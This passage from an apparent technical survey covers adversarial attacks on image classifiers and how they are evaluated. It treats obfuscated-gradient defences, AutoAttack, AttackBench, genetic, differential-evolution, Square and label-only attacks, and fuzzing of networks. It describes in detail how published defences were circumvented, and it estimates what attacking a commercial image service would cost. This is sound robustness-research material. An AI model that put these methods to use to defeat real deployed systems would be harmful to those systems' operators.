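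Other defences run a long computation on each input before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through the steps. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy, and BPDA cut this to 9%. An attacker can also write the input as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only inputs that the long computation leaves unchanged. The attack can then skip that computation and follow the gradient in z.

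The two defences without obfuscated gradients both trained on adversarial inputs, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their claims.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
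- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger epsilon does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images crafted on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack had cut it only to 80%.

The two-neuron network shows the fourth sign, although nobody designed it to hide anything. PGD from the centre finds no adversarial input, while 100,000 random points would include about 1,400. In the imagined 784-input version, random sampling would find none either, so a network can pass this test and still have adversarial inputs. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless came to treat the list as a sufficient test,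 and argue that it cannot be conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, based on how that defence works. By 2020 nearly every paper that proposed a defence included one. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent different ideas, and circumvented all thirteen with well-known techniques.

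For eight versions of seven defences, all on CIFAR-10, they give accuracies before and after at the same L-infinity epsilon:

| Defence | Epsilon | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
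| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Not every defence collapsed. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, ended up with accuracy under attack close to the 42.5% that its underlying network achieves without it. Nearly all of the remaining robustness therefore came from that network's adversarial training.

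k-Winners-Take-All deliberately breaks the gradient. In each layer it keeps the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs survive, so the loss is a mass of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau gives no warning of the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations and took 100 steps. That means about two million evaluations per image, far more than an ordinary PGD attack uses.

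Several of the thirteen defences try to detect and reject adversarial inputs. One adds noise to the image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. It catches standard attacks because PGD tends to produce inputs on which the network is abnormally confident, while C&W produces inputs so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for inputs whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. These inputs always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

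Sometimes the original adaptive attack optimised the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the label unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and tried to push its score above all the others. This lowered the accuracy from 55% to 37%.

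### The parts of AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein agreed that many evaluations were too weak, but thought the field also needed a test that works without tuning. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as not robust if any attack succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and AutoAttack sets this to 100. The first step size is 2·epsilon, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. Each later step also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. At fixed checkpoints, which for 100 iterations come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

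- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, the search returns to the best point it has found. It therefore explores widely at first, then searches more finely around its best candidate.

One version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If zy is the logit of the correct class and z(1), z(2), z(3) are the logits in decreasing order, then

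DLR = −(zy − highest logit of any other class) / (z(1) − z(3))

The numerator is the margin, and dividing it by another difference between logits makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. If every logit is 100 times larger, the DLR loss is −300/600, still −0.5, but the cross-entropy loss falls from about 0.05 to about 10^−130, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR loss unchanged. The DLR loss becomes positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input.

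AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR and runs it once for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original input. The numerator becomes the correct class's logit minus the target's, and the average of z(3) and z(4) replaces z(3) in the denominator. Otherwise, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attack did.

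The new loss matters more than the new step-size rule. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. The fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best with cross-entropy left the networks with an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with DLR. The plain margin loss from C&W did nearly as well on average, at 49.46%. On individual networks, however, it was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

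The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it approximates the decision boundary as linear and looks for the closest point beyond it. AutoAttack again tries nine target classes, which keeps the amount of computation manageable on datasets with hundreds of classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses no gradient, so a defence cannot stop it merely by hiding gradients.

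The APGD runs take a total of 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image, FAB takes another 900 iterations, and Square Attack can make up to 5,000 queries. But a better step-size rule cannot correct a gradient that points the wrong way. When APGD starts from the centre of the two-neuron network's perturbation set, its first step lands on (1, 1) and the search stays there. The DLR loss cannot be used here because it needs at least three classes. FAB's linear approximation puts the boundary at (1.417, 1.417), outside the perturbation set.

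### What AutoAttack finds and what it misses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

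Results for five of the networks show why AutoAttack needs several different attacks. The figures are accuracies in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
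| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the network from Pang and colleagues, maximizing cross-entropy almost completely fails, while maximizing DLR finds an error for every image. FAB has no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack does better than all the gradient attacks. Square Attack is also the strongest single attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which has no special mechanism for hiding gradients.

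Fixed settings make results from different papers comparable and prevent a tester from choosing a bad step size or too few iterations. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published testing guidelines often overestimated robustness. The researchers had to tune the attacks themselves, and someone testing their own defence has little incentive to keep tuning once the results look good.

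But AutoAttack is a fixed test, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack left the k-Winners-Take-All defence with 18.50% accuracy, and their own hand-designed attack reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack did better on adversarially trained versions of ME-Net, leaving 26.3% accuracy compared with 32% for their hand-designed attack, although the two groups may have tested different trained copies.

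A proof can sometimes limit how many adversarial inputs AutoAttack could have missed. One of the MNIST networks had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at epsilon 0.3, meaning that at least that share of test images was proven to have no adversarial inputs within that distance. AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so it could have missed adversarial inputs for at most 0.64% of the test images. Without a certificate, AutoAttack's result doesn't limit how many it could have missed.

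Randomised defences need a modified version of AutoAttack. FAB stops very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label. One randomised defence kept 63.07% accuracy against FAB, compared with 11.69% against APGD with cross-entropy, so Croce and Hein dropped FAB for randomised defences. For most of these defences, they also averaged each APGD step over 20 gradients and each Square Attack decision over 20 forward passes. The modified version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

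AutoAttack can also be less reliable against defences that adapt to each input at test time, as PixelDefend does. It uses whatever gradient the defence's code returns and has no equivalent of BPDA, so if that gradient is useless, its three gradient-based attacks may all fail. A tester also can't apply AutoAttack directly to a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, because a successful attack must avoid rejection as well.

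### AttackBench

RobustBench, a public benchmark, compares defended networks, each at a single perturbation size, while AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares attacks. AttackBench tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. It runs them against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some undefended and one with a defence that hides its gradient.

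AttackBench allows every attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It counts the passes itself and keeps the best adversarial input the attack finds, even if the attack would have returned a worse one. For attacks that work at a fixed epsilon, it searches for the smallest epsilon at which they succeed. The shared limit on passes puts attacks designed for long runs at a disadvantage. C&W implementations typically default to 10,000 steps, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the runs.

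To score an attack, AttackBench plots the network's remaining accuracy against epsilon and measures the area under the curve. A smaller area means that the attack found closer adversarial inputs. The reference curve uses the closest adversarial input that any of the attacks found for each image. The optimality score is

(C·E − area for this attack) / (C·E − area for the reference)

where C is the network's accuracy without an attack and E is the epsilon at which the reference accuracy reaches zero.

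Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the closest known adversarial inputs are at distances 1 and 2. The reference accuracy is 100% up to distance 1 and 50% from there to distance 2, so its area is 1.5. An attack that finds errors at distances 1.5 and 2 has an area of 1.75. With C = 1 and E = 2, its score is 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better. If every attack on the two-neuron network followed the slope from the centre to the boundary at 1.417, they would all score 100%, even though the nearest error is at 0.833.

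For L-infinity perturbations, APGD with targeted DLR scored highest on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. BIM, from 2016, was close behind at 94.6% and 98%. The gap was larger for L0, where the minimum-norm attack σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and the next best attack scored 85.3%. DDN, another minimum-norm attack, scored highest for L2 on ImageNet and tied with APGD for first on CIFAR-10. For L1, the best attacks were PDPGD on CIFAR-10 and APGD on ImageNet. None of these top-scoring attacks used a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's decision to replace it.

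The implementation could matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 with L1 perturbations, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbations. Some implementations of C&W and FAB used two backward passes when one was enough. Torchattacks' DeepFool crashed on certain class labels, and Foolbox's L0 version of the FMN attack also crashed.

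Even an attack's original code could do badly with its default settings. On ImageNet with L-infinity perturbations, the original APGD code, which used the cross-entropy loss by default, scored 39.1%. The AdvLib library's version, which used the DLR loss by default, scored 97%.

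## Evolutionary and random search without gradients

Square Attack, the only part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, was its strongest single attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The main drawback of evolutionary and random searches like this one is the number of queries they need. Most of them need a score for every class, but some need only the predicted label.

### The genetic algorithm in GenAttack

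A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and replaces it generation by generation. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used one to push images into a wrong class t chosen in advance:

1. **Population.** Make six copies of the original image and add random noise between −epsilon and epsilon to every coordinate.
2. **Fitness.** Query the network on each candidate and compute the log of class t's probability minus the log of all the other classes' combined probability. Stop if the fittest candidate already has label t.
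3. **Selection.** Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation. For each of the other five places, draw two parents at random, giving fitter candidates a higher chance.
4. **Crossover.** Build a child by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other.
5. **Mutation.** Add random noise to a few of the child's coordinates (each has a 5% chance in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs), clip the child to the perturbation set, and return to step 2.

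The fitter parent is meant to supply more of the child's coordinates, but under the printed formula it does not always do so. The first parent's share is fitness1/(fitness1 + fitness2). Fitness is negative until class t has more than half the probability, so for most of the search the less fit parent supplies more of the coordinates. With fitness values of −1 and −3, the fitter parent supplies only a quarter of them. Using the selection probabilities from step 3 instead would avoid the problem.

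A larger population needs fewer generations but more queries per generation. Alzantot and colleagues compared population sizes on 20 images and chose a population of six for GenAttack. The attack then needed a median of 996 queries on MNIST at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3, and 804 on CIFAR-10 at 0.05. ZOO, an earlier black-box attack that estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, needed more than two million queries on each dataset.

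### A population on the two-neuron network

With only two classes, GenAttack's fitness is the margin with its sign reversed. If epsilon is again 1, a uniform random sample from the square is adversarial with probability 1/72, so a first generation of 50 contains at least one adversarial input with probability 1 − (71/72)^50, or about 50%.

The search can succeed from a weaker start than that. The lowest margin on the misleading side is 0.25, at the corner (1, 1). On the other side, the margin is below 0.25 wherever the sum s is below −1.5, which is 1/32 of the square. Any candidate in that region is fitter than every candidate on the misleading side, and small mutations lead from it to (−1, −1). A population of 50 contains such a candidate with probability 1 − (31/32)^50, or about 80%. For a population of six, the probability is only 17%.

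Without such a candidate, selection tends to move the population to the wrong corner. For example, the candidate (0.9, 0.7) has a margin of 0.37, and (−0.7, −0.5) has a margin of 0.70. The first is fitter, although the second is already on the steep slope towards the error. Crossing them gives (0.9, −0.5) or (−0.7, 0.7), with margins of 0.73 and 0.85, both worse than either parent. Once a candidate reaches (1, 1), only a point with both coordinates below −0.5 can beat it. GenAttack's mutations change a coordinate by at most epsilon, so the population would have to pass through worse candidates to reach such a point.

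### Differential evolution and the one-pixel attack

Differential evolution creates new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used it to change a single pixel by any amount. Each candidate is just five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The population has 400 candidates, and each generation produces 400 children by the rule

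child = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

where a, b and c are candidates drawn at random. (Su and colleagues print a plus sign in place of the minus, but the standard method uses the difference.) As the population draws together, the differences shrink and so do the steps. Each child competes only with its own parent, which keeps one good candidate from taking over the population quickly.

On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, one pixel was enough to change the label of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of correctly classified images on three networks. Su and colleagues' better-known rates, from 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a Kaggle version of the test set. Many of its images contain noise or other alterations, and they did not exclude images that the networks already misclassified. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of 150 images against AlexNet, an older network. The average search took 12,400 to 20,000 queries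 on CIFAR-10 and 25,600 on ImageNet.

Changing random pixels to random colours also worked on the Kaggle images, with success rates of 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6%. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to differential evolution, because the paper gives the random search budget as 100 tries in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another.

### Evolution strategies as gradient estimates

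An evolution strategy samples random points around the current input and uses their scores to decide where to move. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, turned this into a gradient estimate for PGD. Let F(x) be the probability of the target class and u1, ..., uk be random vectors whose coordinates come from a standard normal distribution. The estimate is

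g = (1 / (2kσ)) · Σ [F(x + σ·ui) − F(x − σ·ui)] · ui

Each pair of queries measures how much F rises or falls along ui. Adding up the vectors, weighted by these changes, reinforces the directions that raise F, while the rest partly cancel. PGD then takes its usual step using the sign of g.

The estimate does not target the gradient at x itself. On average it equals the gradient of F after smoothing, that is, after averaging F over a cloud of points whose width is set by σ. In the two-neuron network, the smoothed margin's slope at the centre, in each coordinate, is

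1.5 · P(s < −1) − 0.3 · P(s > −0.5)

where P is the probability for a random point in the cloud. At σ = 0.1, nearly every point has s above −0.5, so the slope is −0.3 and PGD heads for the wrong corner. At σ = 1, the slope is 1.5 × 0.240 − 0.3 × 0.638, or about +0.17, and PGD heads for the adversarial one. The direction changes at a σ of about 0.66. A wide cloud can therefore get an attack past a misleading slope, but it also blurs small features that a narrow cloud would pick up.

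On Inception v3 at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.05, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues produced the chosen wrong label on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. GenAttack succeeded on all 100 images it was tested on, with a median of 11,081 queries, which is 4% fewer. Alzantot and colleagues reported that GenAttack needed 25% fewer queries because they used a figure of 14,737 for the attack by Ilyas and colleagues.

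### Square Attack

Square Attack keeps only one candidate and never estimates a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start the L-infinity version by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel moves up or down by the full epsilon. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. In each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to either +epsilon or −epsilon.
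3. Query the network and keep the change only if the margin fell.

Each square covers 5% of the image at first, and later squares are smaller, following a fixed schedule. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, the side length falls from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries.

The attack uses only the extreme values because successful L-infinity perturbations usually lie at the limits of the perturbation set. The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete filter windows. In their tests on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 when it changed squares with independent signs, and 73 when it changed squares with one sign per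 channel.

The table gives results for attacks that use scores. The medians count successful attacks only.

| Attack | Goal | Network | Norm and epsilon | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | Chosen label | MNIST network | L-infinity, 0.3 | 100% | 996 |
| GenAttack | Chosen label | CIFAR-10 network | L-infinity, 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| GenAttack | Chosen label | Inception v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
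| Evolution strategy | Chosen label | Inception v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | Inception v3 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 99.7% | 24 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 100% | 11 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | VGG-16 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 100% | 1 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | Inception v3 | L2, 5 | 92.9% | 385 |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label | ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 99.3% | 170 |

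These results date from 2018 and 2019, and all the networks were undefended. Square Attack's counts are much lower partly because it had an easier goal, which was to produce any wrong label. The stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on more than half of the images.

Large patches can also find errors that random restarts miss. The imagined network with 784 inputs has a margin that depends on their average, and it errs when every input is at −1. On MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues used first squares that cover 80% of the image. In about half of all runs, the first such square would set 625 of the 784 inputs to −1. That typically lowers the margin to about 0.1, which is lower than anywhere on the misleading side, and later squares then reach the error. This works only because the error requires the same sign everywhere. If it required a scrambled pattern of +1 and −1, squares of a single sign would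 not come close to it.

### How query counts grow with the input

Nudging each coordinate in turn to estimate a gradient takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single step on Inception v3. Random directions are cheaper but give a rougher estimate. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, an estimate from k random directions in d dimensions makes an angle with the true gradient whose cosine is about

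√(k / (k + d))

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) takes d/3 directions, or 2d/3 queries. That is about 2,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 179,000 for an Inception v3 image. For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries grows in proportion to d.

An attack does not need an accurate gradient at every step, because the errors in successive rough steps partly cancel. The evolution strategy used a median of 11,550 queries for a whole attack, far fewer than a single 60-degree gradient estimate requires.

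Larger inputs still take more queries to attack. Without its refinements for large images, GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries on CIFAR-10 and 97,493 on Inception v3, at the same epsilon. The Inception v3 input had 87 times as many coordinates and took 121 times as many queries, although the networks and the number of classes also differed.

The refinements cut the median from 97,493 to 11,081. Alzantot and colleagues searched for noise on a coarser grid, then smoothly enlarged the noise to the size of the image. They give the grid's size as 96, presumably 96 by 96 pixels, which would reduce the search from 268,203 numbers to 27,648. They also made mutations rarer and smaller whenever the search stalled. They do not report how much each change contributed.

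Tiling is a similar idea. The attack divides the image into square tiles and applies one change to each whole tile. Some versions later split the tiles into smaller ones. Square Attack can place its squares anywhere instead of on a fixed grid. All these methods use fewer queries because they rule out most perturbations in advance, so they can miss an error that requires a fine pattern.

A larger image is not always harder to attack. Many small changes can add up to a large change in the score, as in FGSM, and a larger image allows more of them. This may help explain why Square Attack needs so few queries on ImageNet networks despite their large inputs.

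### Attacks that use only the label

When a system returns only a label, most small changes to a correctly classified input don't change the output. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an input that the network already misclassifies, even if it is far from the original, and move it towards the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise that the network misclassifies. Each step moves in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original input constant, then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the new point only if the network still misclassifies it. It adjusts its step size so that about half of the sideways moves land on misclassified points, a sign that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

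In the two-neuron network, finding a starting point inside the square takes 72 random samples on average. Every error in the square lies in the triangle at (−1, −1), so the attack starts in that triangle and can move to the nearest error, close to (−5/6, −5/6). The slope that misleads gradient attacks at the centre does not affect this attack.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found adversarial inputs about as close to the original images as those from gradient attacks, but it took 1.2 million forward passes per image. C&W took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool took 7 forward and 37 backward.

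Later attacks got more information from each label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) first finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search. It then queries the network at many points a tiny distance away and averages their directions, counting a direction as positive if the label is wrong and negative if it is right. The average approximates the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The attack takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by another binary search towards the original input, and repeats.

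Chen and colleagues compared it with the Boundary Attack and Opt, another label-only method, on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows the median L2 distance from the original image to an input that ResNet-50 gives any wrong label.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

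HopSkipJump was still improving on ImageNet after 25,000 queries but levelled off sooner on MNIST. Chen and colleagues suspect that input size is part of the reason.

Opt searches for the direction in which the boundary is closest, and measures each distance by a binary search that takes tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces most of these measurements with single queries. To compare a new direction with the current one, it tests the point at the current distance in the new direction. If the network misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction. Cheng and colleagues report that this cuts the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10. Their convergence bound contains a term d/√Q, where Q is the number of directions tested per step. If d doubles, Q must quadruple to keep this term constant, though such a bound may be far from what happens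 in practice.

Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder. When the network returned only labels, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with the share of randomly perturbed copies that received the target label. They succeeded on 90 of 100 images on Inception v3 at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.05, with a median of 2.7 million queries. When the network also returned the probability of its top label, the median fell to 49,624 queries.

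### Evolved images with no original

Evolutionary search can also produce images from scratch. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports evolved images that people cannot recognise but that networks assign to familiar classes with near certainty. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the algorithm evolves images for many classes at once, using the network's output as the fitness.

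These images are not adversarial inputs in the sense used here, because there is no original image, correct label or perturbation set. They show that a network can be highly confident about an image far from anything it was trained on, but not how easily a small change can make it misclassify a real photograph. Producing them does not require evolution, since gradient ascent also yields such images.

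### When the search is worth its cost

When an attacker can get useful gradients, gradient attacks are usually stronger and need less computation. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, every gradient attack in AutoAttack fooled the network more often than Square Attack did. Search without gradients makes sense when the weights are unavailable, part of the system is not differentiable, or the gradient is masked.

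GenAttack shows the benefit of evolutionary search when a defence has non-differentiable parts. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 95% of images against a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels, with a median of 16,301 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 8%. Against JPEG compression, at a larger epsilon of 0.15, GenAttack succeeded on 89% and ZOO on none. BPDA can also defeat such defences, but the attacker must know what the defence does. Defences that use randomness increase the number of queries needed. Against a CIFAR-10 defence that drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, GenAttack averaged the results of 32 queries for each candidate, needed a median of about 188,000 queries and succeeded on 70% of images.

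Square Attack can find adversarial inputs that PGD misses because the gradient is masked. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network to resist L-infinity perturbations. Against L2 perturbations with an epsilon of 2.5, it kept 36.0% accuracy under PGD with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% under one run of Square Attack with 10,000 queries. The Boundary Attack also found adversarial inputs for defensively distilled networks on which FGSM failed, though on CIFAR-10 they were about 1.5 times as far from the originals as those for an ordinary network.

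Querying a commercial service costs money and takes time. In 2018, Clarifai's image-recognition service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the evolution strategy's median attack would cost about $22, while the label-only version would cost nearly $6,500. The label-only attack would also take 25 hours under the limit of 1,800 requests per minute that Chen and colleagues cite for Google's image service. A provider may notice so many similar queries and block them.

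Sampling can work well on networks with few inputs. In *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, Das, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has only five inputs. Their method draws random points from the allowed box, keeps the best and shrinks the box around them. It found a counterexample in every case where the comparison verifiers reported one, usually in less time. Das and colleagues warn that failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee safety. In the two-neuron network, for instance, if the best early samples lie near (1, 1), shrinking the box can permanently exclude the adversarial corner.

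Uniform random sampling can put a statistical upper limit on how much of the perturbation set is adversarial. If 10,000 independent samples contain no error, then with 95% confidence adversarial inputs fill less than 0.03% of the set. The adversarial region of the 784-input network is far smaller than that. An evolutionary search doesn't provide such a limit, because it chooses each new candidate based on the results of earlier ones.

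## Coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks

In ordinary software testing, a fuzzer looks for inputs that make a program crash. Suppose a program crashes only when its input is one particular sequence of four bytes. Random guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes the program run code that no earlier input has reached. A fuzzer that saves such inputs and alters them further, one byte at a time, takes only about 4,100 tries. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer work this way and have found thousands of bugs.

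Lines of code say little about a neural network, because it runs nearly the same operations whatever its input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten random test inputs through each of fifteen networks. The ten inputs executed every line of code but activated at most a third of the neurons. This is why fuzzers for neural networks track neurons instead of code, in a loop of five steps:

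1. Pick a seed from a queue, which at the start holds ordinary inputs.
2. Mutate it many times, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness.
3. Run the network on the whole batch of mutants and record the neurons' outputs.
4. Test whether each final output is wrong, and save the failures.
5. Add to the queue any mutants that produced new coverage, and return to step 1.

Fuzzing differs from evolutionary search in the last step. GenAttack keeps candidates that score better, while a fuzzer keeps inputs that the network processes in a new way, even if the margin has risen.

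Fuzzers usually favour recent additions to the queue. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) makes an entry e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to be chosen as one added a time step earlier. *CoCoFuzzing* (2021), which tests networks that process program code, selects mutations greedily. It tries every available mutation, keeps the one that activates the most new neurons, and stops after three mutations of the same program.

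### Judging an output without a known answer

A crash shows that a program has failed, but a mutated image has no label to check the network's answer against. One solution is to make only harmless changes and require the network's label to stay the same. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses four pixel changes (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four geometric ones (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). An image may undergo only one geometric change, because several in a row could make it unrecognisable. Pixel changes can accumulate, but if they alter more than a set share of the pixels, no pixel may change by more than a set fraction of the brightness range. Xie and colleagues assumed that images within these limits keep their meaning, and did not have people check.

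The other substitute is to run several networks built for the same task and look for disagreement. If they label the same image differently, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't identify which. This method misses errors that all the networks share.

### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

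The printed formula requires a neuron to exceed t on every test to count as covered, but the text makes clear that one test is enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 random MNIST images brought it close to 100%. Pei and colleagues used all 10,000 test images and reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three MNIST networks, because they rescaled the outputs and set the threshold at 0.75.

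In the two-neuron network, two tests can reach full coverage at a threshold of zero without finding a fault. The input (0, 0) switches on h1, and (−0.9, −0.5) switches on h2. The margins are 0.85 and 0.4, so the network classifies both inputs correctly.

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, low and high. With N neurons in total:

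- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range from low to high into k equal sections. It equals (sections that some test reaches) / (k·N).
- Boundary coverage equals (neurons pushed above high + neurons pushed below low) / (2·N).
- Strong activation coverage equals (neurons pushed above high) / N.
- Top-k coverage equals (neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on some test) / N.

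If a ReLU neuron's lowest output on the training data is zero, no test input can produce a lower one, so boundary coverage in a network of such neurons cannot exceed 50%.

Whether meeting these criteria requires a test that exposes the fault depends on the training data. In the two-neuron network, errors in the square occur only when h2 is above 2/3. If h2 reaches at most 0.4 on the training data, tests can cover every section of its range, however fine, without an error. One more test with h2 at 0.5 satisfies strong activation coverage for that neuron, and its margin is still 0.25. If h2 reached 1 on the training data, dividing its range into three sections would be enough to force an error, since the top section would begin at 2/3.

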